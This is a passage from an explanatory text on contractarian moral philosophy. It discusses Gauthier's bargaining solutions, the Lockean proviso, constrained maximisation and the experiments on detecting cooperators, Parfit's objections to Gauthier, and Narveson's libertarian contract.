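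Nalebuff (2019) found that Nash's assumptions can also lead to different answers depending on how the negotiation is described. The parties can think of an outcome as a gain over having no deal, or as a sacrifice from their ideal. Nalebuff looks for solutions that are the same under both descriptions. He rescales payoffs so that each party's disagreement payoff is 0 and its best possible payoff is 1, then shows that any such solution must lie between the one with the largest total of rescaled gains and the one with the largest equal rescaled gains. In the farmers' case, these limits are five loads each and Gauthier's 6.67 and 3.33, so even this requirement does not settle the farmers' disagreement.

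### Would equals have to split equally?

Both solutions rely on symmetry, the assumption that two bargainers in identical positions must gain equally. Gauthier justified it by the bargainers' equal rationality, since no rational person expects another to make a concession that she would refuse in the other's place.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Thrasher objects that symmetry is a substantive constraint that contractarians have no right to assume. Suppose B can also use all ten loads, so that the farmers' positions are identical. If B expects A to insist on six, B does better to accept four than to get nothing. If A expects B to accept four, A has no reason to ask for less, so neither is reasoning badly. They could equally well settle on four for A and six for B, or on an even split. Neither farmer can improve on any of these agreements alone.

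Johanna Thoma defends the assumption. She argues that contractarians can derive symmetry without any moral premise if they are clear that they are asking what rational agents would agree on if they deliberated together about how to organise society.

If a theory describes A and B the same way, it has no grounds for predicting that A will get more. But two real farmers might follow a local custom that whoever found the water takes six loads, and nothing in the idea of rationality requires the other farmer to turn down four. Symmetry seems a reasonable limit on what an abstract theory can recommend, but this doesn't show that anyone who accepts an unequal split has made a mistake.

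Ordinary moral judgement does not settle the matter either. Many studies have found that people favour equal division, but one theory holds that moral judgements track what rational negotiators would accept, given their relative power. In *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman suggest that people's judgements depend on whether the logic of bargaining drives the interaction. If so, people may judge the same division differently when they see it as negotiation than when they see it as sharing.

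### Where the bargaining starts

A farmer can improve his share by changing what happens without a deal, as Jack did with his threat to Zack. Suppose that before they discuss the deep well, A forces B at gunpoint to dig a shallow one, which gives A four loads of water and B none. A will go on doing this if the talks fail. Counting only the water, A's disagreement payoff rises from 0 to 4 while B's stays at 0. The same rule now gives A 7.27 of the ten loads and B 2.73, with each conceding about 45 per cent of what he could have gained. Nash's solution also rewards A's use of force, giving him 7 loads and B 3.

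Gauthier therefore restricts what may count as a starting point. Before bargaining starts, his Lockean proviso forbids people to better their own position by worsening someone else's. The only exception is for people who cannot otherwise avoid becoming worse off themselves. John Locke had said that people who take land from the common stock must leave enough and as good for others, and Gauthier adapted the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick's version of this idea.

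Gauthier decides whether one person has worsened another's position by asking how the second would have fared without the first. If A walks past a drowning stranger, the stranger is no worse off than if A had never come by, so the proviso does not require A to rescue him. If A pushed the stranger in, the stranger is worse off, so the proviso forbids the push. It also forbids A to make B dig at gunpoint, since without A, B could have spent those days on his own land. The bargaining must then start from 0 for each, and the farmers return to 6.67 and 3.33.

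According to Lehning, Gauthier derives a set of rights from this test. People have a right to their own bodies and abilities, because nobody else could use these if their owner were absent. They also have a right to compensation if someone takes what they have made. Exclusive ownership of land comes later, on the grounds that people produce more when their holdings are secure and can then trade. Each change must leave everyone with at least as much as they could expect before it, but the gains may be very unequal.

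Under the right to compensation, someone who takes a farmer's crop must leave her with no net loss, but need not pay what she could have charged in a market. Mack argues that when a right is this weak, taking something by force and paying for it afterwards is at most a civil wrong, not a crime.

The test also permits some harms. In one of Gauthier's examples, Columbus settles among people who use their land in common, and they are worse off because he makes it more crowded. But he is entirely self-sufficient and would have done as well if the land had been empty, so he has not bettered himself through them and has not broken the proviso.

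Rawls would reject the comparison on which all this rests, because he saw no sense in working out how well people would have done outside society and then adjusting their shares to match. Gauthier himself remarked that Gretzky's hockey talent would be of little benefit to him without an audience. It is much harder to say what a surgeon or a software engineer would have had without other people than to say what B would have done last week if A had left him alone.

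### Masters, slaves and threats

To explain why A, who has the gun, would accept the proviso, Gauthier tells a story about a society of masters and slaves, which *Morals by Convention* (Chiotis 2012) retells. The masters find slavery expensive to enforce, so they propose a contract to abolish it on terms that still favour them. The slaves accept because almost anything would be an improvement. Once free, they have no reason to keep the agreement, since they accepted its terms only to escape coercion. The masters have then given up their means of control without gaining willing cooperation.

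Gauthier concludes that bargains struck under coercion are unstable. If A wants B's voluntary cooperation, he has to offer terms that B would have accepted without being threatened. B might agree to 2.73 loads at gunpoint, but once A puts the gun away, B may stop cooperating because he could have had 3.33 loads without the threat.

The argument works if A gives up the gun. If A keeps it, B will go back to digging for nothing as soon as he breaks the agreement, so B still has reason to settle for 2.73. A then has to keep the threat believable, which takes weapons and watchfulness. Bargaining from force gets A about 0.6 of a load more than he would get under the proviso. If keeping B afraid uses up more than that, A does better to accept the proviso; otherwise, he does better to go on threatening. Gauthier's reply therefore shows that coercion uses up some of what the master gains, but not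 that every master would do better without it.

B could try to get better terms by becoming the kind of person who refuses unfair ones even when refusing hurts him. If A knew this, he could expect only the four loads he gets by force, so he would do better to offer fair terms and receive 6.67. But A could become equally stubborn about getting 7.27, and B would then gain nothing by refusing. Gauthier therefore has to argue that it is rational to be stubborn about fair terms but not about unfair ones, and that argument depends on his account of why rational people keep agreements at all.

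Rawls's objection that such bargains give to each according to his threat advantage also covers threats that nobody would profit from carrying out. Suppose A threatens to fill in the deep well unless B accepts one load. Filling it in would deprive A of water too. As Braybrooke notes, Gauthier treats a threat as spurious if carrying it out would hurt the person making it even slightly. If A is rational, he won't fill in the well, so B can ignore the threat.

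This removes many threats from the bargaining, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of Gauthier's theory. He argues that a disposition to cooperate can benefit the person who has it. A disposition to carry out threats even when doing so would harm him might benefit him too, and Gauthier himself extended his argument to deterrence. If A can make himself the kind of man who would fill in the well, his threat is no longer spurious, and only the proviso stops him from gaining from it.

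### Does the proviso come from self-interest?

So much of the theory depends on the proviso, which the parties do not agree to. Gauthier acknowledges this, warning that the phrase "morals by agreement" may mislead because rights are the starting point for agreement, not its outcome. Lehning objects that these rights are moral assumptions, and that the rest of the theory mostly spells out their consequences. He thinks the theory would be stronger with two agreements, one on people's initial rights and a later one on how to share the gains from cooperation.

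The problem with Lehning's proposal is that the first agreement would need its own disagreement point. If that point is the state of nature, A can use his gun as a threat in that negotiation too. A contractarian who chooses a less coercive point has to justify the choice, as Gauthier had to.

One of Gauthier's two arguments for the proviso is that people who expect to gain from cooperating have reason to accept it, because they cannot have stable voluntary cooperation without it. He says that without the prospect of society the proviso "would have no rationale". Mack raises a problem for this argument with the case of two neighbours who have nothing to offer each other except to stop fighting. If peace does not count as cooperation, the proviso does not apply to them, and nothing forbids either from attacking. If peace does count, as Gauthier says elsewhere, then the ban on attacking is something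 they agree to rather than a condition that must hold before they can agree. Narveson takes the second option and presents restrictions on force as the way out of Hobbes's war.

In Gauthier's other argument, an ideal actor chooses principles for everyone without knowing which person she is. He calls this position the Archimedean point. She wants as much for herself as possible, but she might turn out to be anyone, so she will not permit some people to gain by making others worse off. She would therefore choose the proviso for both the masters and the slaves. Gauthier thinks it matters that this impartial argument leads to the same principle as the argument from the position of real people.

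Lehning replies that both arguments assume what they need to prove. The ideal actor counts a person's natural talents as belonging to that person before any agreement, so it is no surprise that she chooses a principle that protects them. A master who knows he is a master can also ask why he should care what he would have chosen without that knowledge. The first argument avoids that question because it appeals to what he wants now, and it gives him a reason to accept the proviso if he needs willing partners and cannot easily frighten them. Beyond those cases, the proviso looks like a moral rule that Gauthier assumed before the bargaining began.

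### The 2013 restatement

Gauthier returned to the question in *Twenty-Five On* (2013), a quarter of a century after his book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he no longer treated the choice of terms as a bargaining problem, because that meant assuming that each party was trying to get as much as possible. He now held that rational people aim at a Pareto-optimal outcome and are unwilling to leave any benefits of cooperation unclaimed. In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), he argued that rational agents work together to bring about an agreed outcome instead of each seeking the best reply to what the others do.

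His new rule, maximin proportionate gain, starts from two figures for each person. The cooperative minimum is her payoff if she gets none of the benefits of cooperation, and the cooperative maximum is her payoff if she gets all the benefits she could. The difference between them is her potential gain. Her proportionate gain is the part of this that she actually receives:

proportionate gain = (payoff received − cooperative minimum) / (cooperative maximum − cooperative minimum)

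The rule chooses the outcome that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. Each farmer's minimum is 0, and the maximum is 10 for A and 5 for B. If they take five loads each, B gets his whole potential gain but A gets only half of his. If A takes 6.67 and B takes 3.33, each gets two thirds, and no other division gives both of them as much. The answer is the same as in 1986, because a person who has conceded one third of her potential gain has received the other two thirds. The two rules give the same result whenever the cooperative minimum equals the old disagreement point.

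Gauthier's reason for accepting the answer has changed. In 1986 he tried to show that people who want as much as possible for themselves would settle on these terms. In 2013 he says that rational cooperators would choose them. He insists that this adds no new motive to self-interest, but it does change what counts as acting rationally. Jack would still get more by confessing while Zack kept silent, so a critic who thinks that rationality means choosing the option with the higher payoff will say that Gauthier has redefined "rational".

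Pareto-optimality does not explain the rule's concern with proportions either. An outcome in which A takes all ten loads and B gets none is Pareto-optimal, and so is Nash's five each. In 1986 Gauthier meant the imagined bargaining to explain why B would refuse the first and A would refuse the second. Without it, he needs another reason for making the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible, and he needs to show how that reason connects to the interests of a bargainer as strong as A.

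## Gauthier on compliance: why keep an agreement when breaking it pays

Suppose one of Hume's two farmers has sold his land and will move far away once his corn is in. His corn ripens first. As before, he ends up 1 better off if he and his neighbour help each other and 4 better off if he takes her help and gives none, but now nobody can punish him later for cheating. His neighbour foresees this, so she doesn't help him and they both lose their crops. Hobbes's answer to the Foole doesn't apply here, because it relies on what a cheat stands to lose in future dealings, and this farmer has none to lose.

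Gauthier thinks the trouble lies in how the farmer makes choices. If he were disposed to keep his word to people who keep theirs, and his neighbour could see this, she would help him and he would gain 1 instead of nothing. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to acquire this disposition, and then argues that it is also rational to act on it. The farmer should therefore spend the day in his neighbour's field, even though he could leave and keep the whole 4. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh describes this as an attempt to justify voluntary compliance with moral principles from instrumental rationality alone.

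### Straightforward and constrained maximisers

A straightforward maximiser chooses whatever best serves her ends in each situation. A constrained maximiser is disposed to cooperate on fair terms with others she expects to cooperate, even when defecting would serve her ends better. Darwall's *Rational Agent, Rational Act* (1986) summarises Gauthier's theory as saying that a person who can make a mutually beneficial agreement in a prisoner's dilemma should keep it, and that in any other situation she should maximise her utility.

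In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier's constrained maximiser cooperates only if she expects to do better than she would if everyone acted separately. Suppose Jack is a constrained maximiser. If he keeps silent, he gets 2/3 if Zack also keeps silent and 0 if Zack confesses. If they both confess, he gets 1/3. So he keeps silent only if he thinks Zack is more likely than not to do the same. If he knows that Zack is a straightforward maximiser, he confesses.

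A straightforward maximiser who takes the long view may also keep promises for years to protect her reputation. But she cheats on the last occasion, when she no longer needs a reputation, whereas a constrained maximiser still cooperates if she expects her partner to. The constrained maximiser's cooperation also answers the argument of Kavka and Skyrms that cheating in the last possible covenant would spread back to the first. If both parties expect cooperation on the last occasion, there is no expected cheating to spread back.

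The argument that Jack does better as a straightforward maximiser, since he gets more by confessing whatever Zack does, assumes that Zack will do the same thing whatever kind of person Jack is. In his 1983 lectures, Gauthier distinguishes choices made in fixed surroundings from choices made in surroundings that respond to the chooser. Jane wants to avoid Brian at a party. If Brian will come unless his father needs him to deliver pizza, she can treat his coming as independent of her choice, but not if he is deciding according to what he expects her to do. The farmer's neighbour is like Brian in the second case, because she considers what kind of man the farmer is before deciding whether to help him.

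Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, meaning that others can detect an agent's disposition better than by chance, but not with certainty. If dispositions were fully visible, two constrained maximisers would always cooperate and get a payoff of 2/3 each, while a straightforward maximiser would always get 1/3. If dispositions were completely hidden, a straightforward maximiser could exploit anyone willing to cooperate.

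### How well people must recognise each other

Gauthier works out how much better than chance people must be at telling constrained maximisers from straightforward ones. A person who defects against a cooperator gets 1, and the cooperator gets 0. Joint cooperation gives each party u″, and joint defection gives each a lower payoff, u′. Let r be the chance that the next person one meets is a constrained maximiser, and p the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one and is exploited.

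Everyone starts from u′, the payoff when nobody cooperates. A constrained maximiser gains u″ − u′ whenever she meets another and they recognise each other, which has probability rp. She loses u′ whenever she meets a straightforward maximiser and is fooled, which has probability (1 − r)q. She can therefore expect:

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u′ whenever he meets a constrained maximiser and fools her, which has probability rq. He can expect:

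u′ + rq(1 − u′)

The constrained maximiser's figure is higher when:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)]

The first term on the right compares what a successful cheat gains with what a successful cooperator gains. The second term grows as constrained maximisers become rarer, because each then meets more people who might exploit her.

With Jack and Zack's payoffs, where u″ is 2/3 and u′ is 1/3, the right-hand side reduces to (r + 1)/r. If half the population are constrained maximisers, p must be more than three times q. The table shows the results for different populations when p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, so p/q is 4.

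| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q must exceed | Constrained maximiser expects | Straightforward maximiser expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 5 | 0.350 | 0.367 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 0.433 | 0.400 |
| 3/4 | 2.33 | 0.517 | 0.433 |

Small changes in people's judgement can reverse the result. If q rises to 0.3 when r is 1/2, the constrained maximiser expects 0.417 and the straightforward maximiser expects 0.433. Constrained maximisation never pays if people are purely guessing, because guessing makes p and q equal, and p/q must be greater than 1 since a successful cheat gains more than a successful cooperator.

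The table also shows that constraint brings no advantage when fewer than a third of people practise it. Someone who grows up among cheats therefore has no reason to become the first constrained maximiser, even if she is a good judge of character. Gauthier's argument gives people a reason to stay in a cooperative society but does not explain how such a society begins.

The formula treats r as given, although everyone else is supposed to be choosing a disposition too. Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's case therefore covers only a single actor who enters a population that follows rules without choosing them. Franssen finds that two rational actors facing each other will both choose constrained maximisation only under very demanding assumptions.

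Two constrained maximisers may fail to cooperate even if each can read the other perfectly. Jack will keep silent if he expects Zack to, and vice versa, which is consistent with both keeping silent or both confessing. Each needs some other reason, such as a promise or a custom, to expect the other to cooperate. Peter Danielson later proposed revised strategies for agents that can inspect one another.

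### Holding out for fair terms

Gauthier still has to explain why a constrained maximiser should keep to fair terms but not to unfair ones. He calls people broadly compliant if they accept any terms that leave them better off than no cooperation, and narrowly compliant if they accept only terms close to a fair bargain. In the farmers' dispute over the well, A can offer a broadly compliant B barely more than nothing but must offer a narrowly compliant B close to 3.33 loads, so B does better by being narrowly compliant.

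If A insists just as firmly on 7.27 loads, their demands total 10.6 loads, but the well yields only ten, so neither gets any water. Gauthier argues that equally rational people cannot each expect the others to give way, so a fair share is the most that everyone can insist on.

This rests on the symmetry assumption that Thrasher disputes. If A has already committed himself to holding out for 7.27 loads and B knows it, B does better to accept 2.73 than to get nothing. Holding out for fair terms works well when others hold out for no more than that, but someone who commits himself first to better terms can do better still.

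### Can people tell who will cooperate?

Gauthier assumed, without testing it, that people are translucent. The economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan ran an experiment on this in 1993. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) describes its design and compares it with later attempts to repeat it. Ninety-nine strangers talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma. They could promise to cooperate, but nobody could enforce the promise. Each person then played with each of the other two and predicted what they would do. A player got $3 for defecting against a cooperator, $2 for mutual cooperation, $1 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a defector. Dividing these payoffs by three gives Jack and Zack's. The 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

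Jeannette Brosig repeated the experiment in 2002 with 143 people who talked in pairs for 10 minutes, and Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt repeated it in 2012 with 158 people. Both found that people predicted cooperation better than chance. Sparks and colleagues added three studies. They measured accuracy by an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from someone who cooperates, divided by the odds that she predicts it from someone who defects. A ratio of 1 would mean that the predictions were no better than chance.

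Their first study, with 60 people in groups of three or four, found a ratio of 0.9, so it gave no sign that people could tell. The second, with 84 people in groups of three, found 2.2. The third, with 158 people, found 4.0, but its players knew that others would learn what they had done. Brosig's data gave 2.6. When Sparks and colleagues combined all six studies, the ratio was 2.19 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). They left out players who openly promised to defect, because their partners always believed them.

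These results support Gauthier's assumption that people can detect dispositions better than by chance, but that is not enough for his argument. Suppose a constrained maximiser trusts 80 per cent of the cooperators she meets. With an odds ratio of 2.19, she will also trust about 65 per cent of the defectors. Taking these figures as p and q, p/q is about 1.2, whereas with the experiment's payoffs it must be above 2 even if nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser. She can raise the ratio by trusting fewer people, but never above 2.19. Constraint could therefore benefit her only if at least 84 per cent of people practised it and she trusted hardly anybody.

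Constraint has better prospects where cheating gains little. If mutual cooperation is worth 0.9 and mutual defection 0.1, p/q needs to exceed only 1.25 when half the population are constrained maximisers. A person who trusts half the cooperators she meets would trust about 31 per cent of the defectors, which gives a ratio of about 1.6. Judgement as good as that in the experiments would then be enough to make constraint advantageous.

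This calculation treats everyone who defected as a straightforward maximiser, but some may have been constrained maximisers who expected their partners to defect. The experiments also measured how well people predict a single choice, whereas Gauthier's argument concerns the standing disposition behind many choices.

People may also be much worse at spotting defectors when they have no reason to think about cheating. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in groups of three for 10 minutes without telling them that a game would follow. The students then played a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two and guessed what each had chosen. They got 109 of 206 guesses right, and chance would have given about 108. About 87 per cent of the guesses matched the guesser's own choice, so the students mostly expected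 others to act as they had.

The earlier experiments are closer to Gauthier's case of two people making an agreement, because the players knew what was at stake, could make promises, and could watch for signs of a lie. But many moral rules apply between strangers who have promised each other nothing. Someone who finds a lost wallet has usually never discussed returning it with the owner, and Manson and colleagues' results suggest that a brief chat would not have told the owner much.

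People who have known each other for years can presumably predict each other's choices better than strangers can after half an hour, although the evidence is thin. The few players in Brosig's study who already knew their partners predicted every choice correctly, while those in the first study by Sparks and colleagues did no better than chance. Long acquaintance also gives a straightforward maximiser a reputation to protect, so Gauthier's argument is probably most convincing among people who already have Hobbes's reason to keep their word.

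### Pretending to be trustworthy

A person who wants the benefits of cooperation might do best to look like a constrained maximiser without being one. If a straightforward maximiser could fool constrained maximisers as often as they recognise each other, with p and q both 0.8 and r at 1/2, his expected utility would be 0.6. A constrained maximiser's would be only 0.333, which is no better than if nobody cooperated.

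Gauthier replies that constrained maximisers have to become good at detecting others' dispositions, because otherwise they cannot benefit from their own. But their partners have an equally strong reason to become good at deception. Frank offered a solution based on emotion. He argued that feelings such as sympathy and gratitude make people generous even when it is not in their interest, and also produce expressions that are hard to fake. If so, the easiest way to look trustworthy would be to have the feelings.

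Manson and colleagues point out a weakness in this account. If a signal of cooperation is harder for cheats to send than for cooperators, natural selection will favour any mutation that lets cheats send it as easily. The signal can stay reliable only as long as no such mutation appears. They also found some evidence that some people already send false signals. After allowing for students' own choices, they found that students expected more cooperation from partners who scored higher on a scale of psychopathic traits.

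*Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes the competition between detection and deception as an evolutionary arms race. The race could end in a standoff, or either side could gain an advantage.

The calculation leaves out drawbacks of faking, such as the effort of keeping up an act and the risk of exposure. For many people, being honest may be easier than pretending to be. But this reason for honesty is weakest for a talented liar, who has the most to gain from cheating.

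### From a useful disposition to a rational act

Even if it pays to have the disposition, it may not be rational to act on it. Derek Parfit makes this objection in the first chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines an armed robber who threatens a man's children to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer move him and the robber gains nothing by making them. It was rational to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Similarly, the farmer may have had good reason to become a man who keeps his word, and still act irrationally when he gives up a day for nothing.

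Gauthier replies that we should judge rationality by dispositions, not by single acts. A disposition is rational if a person who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other, and an act is rational if it expresses such a disposition. He thinks straightforward maximisation fails by its own standard, since someone who uses it to choose a disposition will choose a different one.

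Parfit would accept that a theory can imply that people should follow a different one, but he denies that this makes the first theory false. Someone might have good reason to acquire the belief that the earth is flat if a billionaire paid her to, but the belief would still be false. Darwall identifies the inference Parfit rejects as the step Gauthier needs, because Gauthier claims that constrained maximisation is the correct theory of rational conduct, not just the theory that it is rational to get oneself to believe.

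Gauthier can answer that the comparison with belief is unfair. Whether the earth is flat does not depend on anyone's interests. Practical reasoning, on an instrumental view, has the purpose of serving the reasoner's ends. If one way of reasoning serves them better over a lifetime, it is hard to see what else could make it wrong. A critic can reply that the farmer's ends have not changed when he stands at the edge of his neighbour's field, and that walking away would now serve them best.

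Parfit also attacks the principle directly. Suppose a man on a desert island has a bomb and forces the only other inhabitant to work for him by threatening to blow them both up. If she could visibly become a person who ignores threats, he would have no reason to threaten her, so acquiring this disposition is rational. Suppose she acquires it and he threatens her anyway, by mistake. Gauthier's principle implies that it is rational for her to ignore the threat, even though she will die as a result.

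In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier changed his test to deal with such cases. A person should now carry out a plan only if she expects to do better by carrying it out than she would have done if she had never adopted it. The farmer who helps his neighbour passes, because he ends up with 1 and would have had nothing if he hadn't committed himself to returning her help. The woman on the island fails, because ignoring the threat will kill her and she would have lived if she had never become a person who ignores threats. Farmer A also fails if he threatened to fill in the well and B refused to give in, because filling it in would leave A with no water, which is worse than if he had made no threat. The new test therefore supports keeping promises but not carrying out failed threats, which the 1986 version seemed to support.

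The revised test still has a consequence that many people reject. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, sincerely intends to drink a mild poison the next afternoon that will make them ill for a day. He pays in the morning, whether or not the person later drinks it. Someone who forms the intention, collects the money and drinks the poison is much better off than if she had never formed the intention, so Gauthier holds that she should drink it. Most people feel that she would be foolish to make herself ill once she has the money.

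The farmer is in a similar position. He can now get either 1 or 4. Gauthier asks him to compare the 1 with the nothing he would have had without the agreement, but getting nothing is no longer a possible outcome. Gauthier needs to explain why that outcome should matter more to the farmer than the 4 he can still get, and he cannot appeal to the neighbour's claim on the farmer without assuming the moral rule he set out to justify.

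Moehler makes a related charge, that Gauthier moralises rationality. He argues that Gauthier builds the disposition to forgo an advantage into his account of rationality instead of deriving it from the pursuit of one's own ends. The charge seems too strong against the claim that the disposition is worth having, since Gauthier defends that claim by counting payoffs. It has more force against the claim that acting on the disposition is rational when cheating would benefit the agent, because an agent who cares only about consequences from now on has no reason to accept that claim.

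### An agreement that nobody made

The farmer at least made a promise to his neighbour, whereas Gauthier wants to justify rules that people never negotiated by showing that they would have agreed to them in an imagined bargain. Dworkin used a painting to illustrate his objection to hypothetical contracts. Suppose its owner would have sold it for $100 on Monday, when he did not know what it was worth, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. Nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have agreed on Monday.

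Contractarians reply that the imagined agreement only shows people the reasons they already have. On the general model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the imaginary bargainers' choice gives real people a reason to comply only insofar as real people share the bargainers' reasons for it. Gauthier's bargainers want to gain from cooperation, and so do most real people. But the bargainers also start from positions that nobody gained by force, and real people often do not. A landowner whose family took its fields by force two centuries ago would have a reason to accept a smaller share if he started without those fields, but he lacks that reason because he has them.

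The argument from dispositions does not close this gap. The farmer gets help because he has a disposition his neighbours look for, and they will look for willingness to keep their own village's rules. If those rules differ from the terms of Gauthier's imagined bargain, someone who follows the imagined terms may find nobody to work with. Following them benefits him only if enough of his neighbours refuse to cooperate on any other terms.

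There are also many imaginary bargains to choose from. People who did not know who they were would agree on one set of terms, people who knew their position but could not use threats on another, and people who could use threats on a third. Someone willing to keep any terms they would have accepted in some situation or other would be committed to almost anything, including selling the painting for $100. So Gauthier has to show why people should keep the terms of his bargain rather than those of another.

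In *Twenty-Five On*, Gauthier answers that real people can't negotiate the terms of their society, so following the terms they would have accepted brings it as close as possible to a voluntary association. That is a good reason for people who want to live in such an association, but Gauthier had also set out to convince straightforward maximisers, who may not want to.

### Gauthier's later account: rational cooperation

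Gauthier's 2013 view that rational people work together towards a Pareto-optimal outcome also changed his answer to the farmer. Hurley's review of Gauthier's collected essays, *Rational Deliberation*, traces how Gauthier came to reject the "dogma that individual actions are rational only if maximizing". On the new view, if Jack expects Zack to cooperate, the rational choice for Jack is to keep silent.

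In 1986, Gauthier accepted that confessing was Jack's best response but argued that Jack would gain by being disposed not to confess. In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality*, he holds instead that rational agents do their part in an agreed outcome. This standard of rationality applies to the act itself, so he no longer needs the awkward step from a useful disposition to a rational act. Rational cooperators still do not sacrifice themselves, since they cooperate only with others they expect to cooperate too.

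The economist Robert Sugden has compared this view with team reasoning, in which each person asks "What should we do?" and then does her part. Team reasoning handles some cases that are hard for the standard theory. Suppose two players must each show a coin without communicating. Both win money if the coins match, and they win more with two heads than with two tails. A player who expects the other to show tails does best by showing tails too, so following the standard advice to make one's best response won't necessarily lead them to choose heads. If each asks what they should do together, the answer is obviously heads. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same question leads Jack and Zack to keep silent.

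The answer depends on who "we" are. A game from Gauthier's 1983 lectures shows the difficulty. Three players, A, B and C, each show heads or tails. If all three match, each gets $1. If A and B match each other but not C, they get $1.50 each and C gets nothing. If A and B don't match, at least one of them loses money. All three showing heads is the only outcome in which each player makes a best response to the others. But if A and B expect C to show heads, they do better as a pair by both showing tails. C can foresee this and show tails too, but then A and B do better with heads, and so on without end.

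Gauthier used the game to argue that egoism is inconsistent, because it requires each player to make her best response and also requires A and B to coordinate for their own benefit. The game also raises a problem for his later theory. The outcome in which A and B take C's dollar is Pareto-optimal, because any change that gives C more leaves A or B with less. If A and B ask what the two of them should do, they will try to bring about this outcome. To include C, Gauthier needs his rule of maximin proportionate gain, and he needs A and B to accept that all three players belong to the group whose gains the rule compares.

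In his later essays, Gauthier also allows reasons that do not come directly from a person's own benefit. Hurley describes how Gauthier compares promising to friendship. A person who helps a friend only when it benefits her is not a true friend, so she misses the benefits of friendship. Similarly, someone who treats a promise as a reason to act can have the benefits of a cooperative life, which are unavailable to someone who asks each time whether keeping it will benefit her. Benefit can still be a standard for judging the practice of promising as a whole. It remains open whether reasons of this kind are moral ones.

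The comparison describes trustworthy people well, since few of them work out what they would gain by cheating a friend. But it will persuade the departing farmer only if he already treats his promise as a reason. If he does not, and his neighbour has wrongly trusted him, he has already had her help and loses nothing by leaving. Gauthier can call him irrational by the 2013 standard, but he still leaves with 4 instead of 1.

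## Narveson: an agreement on liberty alone

Jan Narveson does not need to prove that the departing farmer is irrational. In an online debate that Liberty Fund (2013) published, he wrote that it is no problem for the theory if cheating often benefits the cheat. Everyone, including the cheats, does far worse when everyone cheats, so everyone has reason to want a rule against cheating. For Narveson, wrongness is "acting against rationally imposed rules for all". The farmer's neighbours can condemn him and bring up their children to behave differently, even though he leaves with 4.

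This gives the farmer less reason than Gauthier hoped to give him. Narveson is more interested in which rules people would agree to, and his list is much shorter than Gauthier's. He thinks they would agree to leave each other alone, but not to a general duty to help or to a formula for sharing what they produce together. The result is libertarianism, the view that each person has a basic right against aggression but no basic right to anyone's assistance.

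### Why Narveson gave up utilitarianism

In *Morality and Utility* (1967), Narveson defended utilitarianism, the view that the right acts or rules are those that do the most good overall. He later abandoned it under the influence of Gauthier and Nozick, according to Nowakowski's *Contractarian Libertarianism of Jan Narveson* (2016).

*Contracting Justice* (Sanders 2007) collects Narveson's objections to utilitarianism. Utilitarians disagree about what the good is and whether different people's shares of it can be added up. Narveson also thinks they can support their claim that the general good outranks one person's good only by definition or intuition, and someone who does not share the intuition has no reason to put the general good first. He also suspects that people are happy partly because they believe their society is just, in which case happiness cannot be what makes it just.

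Narveson still thought utilitarian rules were reasonable where people cannot tell who will benefit. Suppose a town has one ambulance and everyone is equally likely to need it. Each resident has the best chance of rescue if the town stations it where it can save the most people, so each has a selfish reason to agree. But a resident who knows she lives too far out for the ambulance to reach her has no such reason. Narveson's contract gives her a veto, so nobody can impose a loss on her merely because others gain more.

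### The argument in six steps

The argument of *The Libertarian Idea* (1988) runs roughly as follows:

1. Morality is a single set of rules for how people treat each other. Everyone is supposed to follow the rules and to encourage others to follow them.
2. People have different values, and they have no shared intuition or authority that could settle which values are correct.
3. A rule for everyone therefore has to give each person a reason that comes from the values she already has.
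4. Whatever people value, others can stop them from pursuing it by violence or fraud. Everyone therefore has reason to want others not to interfere, and to accept the same limit in return.
5. A general duty to help others fails this test, because some people would expect to give more than they got back.
6. The rule that everyone can accept is therefore mutual non-interference. People must arrange anything further among themselves.

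The fourth step relies on Hobbes's claim that even the weakest person can kill the strongest. In a later chapter on the social contract, Narveson explains that he needs people to be roughly equal in their power to make each other's lives worse, though they may differ enormously in what they can produce. He adds that avoiding harm to people is usually easy, whereas helping them takes effort and resources.

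Narveson objects only to forcing people to help others. He thinks people should regard helpfulness as a virtue, and that those who refuse to help may have to put up with their neighbours' disapproval.

Narveson seems to treat two kinds of refusal differently. There is no duty to help if a rich woman rejects it, but the ban on robbery stands even if a robber rejects it, and Narveson says everyone else is then at war with him. He can defend the difference by asking what each would think if everybody acted the same way. The robber does not want others to rob him, but the rich woman might be content to live where nobody has to help anybody. This is a good answer if she can do without help, so the fifth step depends on facts about who is likely to need it.

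### An agreement that nobody signs

Narveson's "agreement" is a shared disposition to refrain from harming others as long as they do the same. Nobody has to sign anything or bargain over terms. He borrows an example from Hume, in which two men in a boat come to row in rhythm without discussing it. Drivers similarly come to keep to one side of the road, and once they do, a newcomer would be foolish to choose the other.

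Narveson's agreement isn't a promise, so he can avoid a problem that Hume raised. If people must keep their promises only because they once promised to, nothing explains why they must keep that first promise. Narveson says instead that people have reason to adopt a rule of promise-keeping because they gain from living under it.

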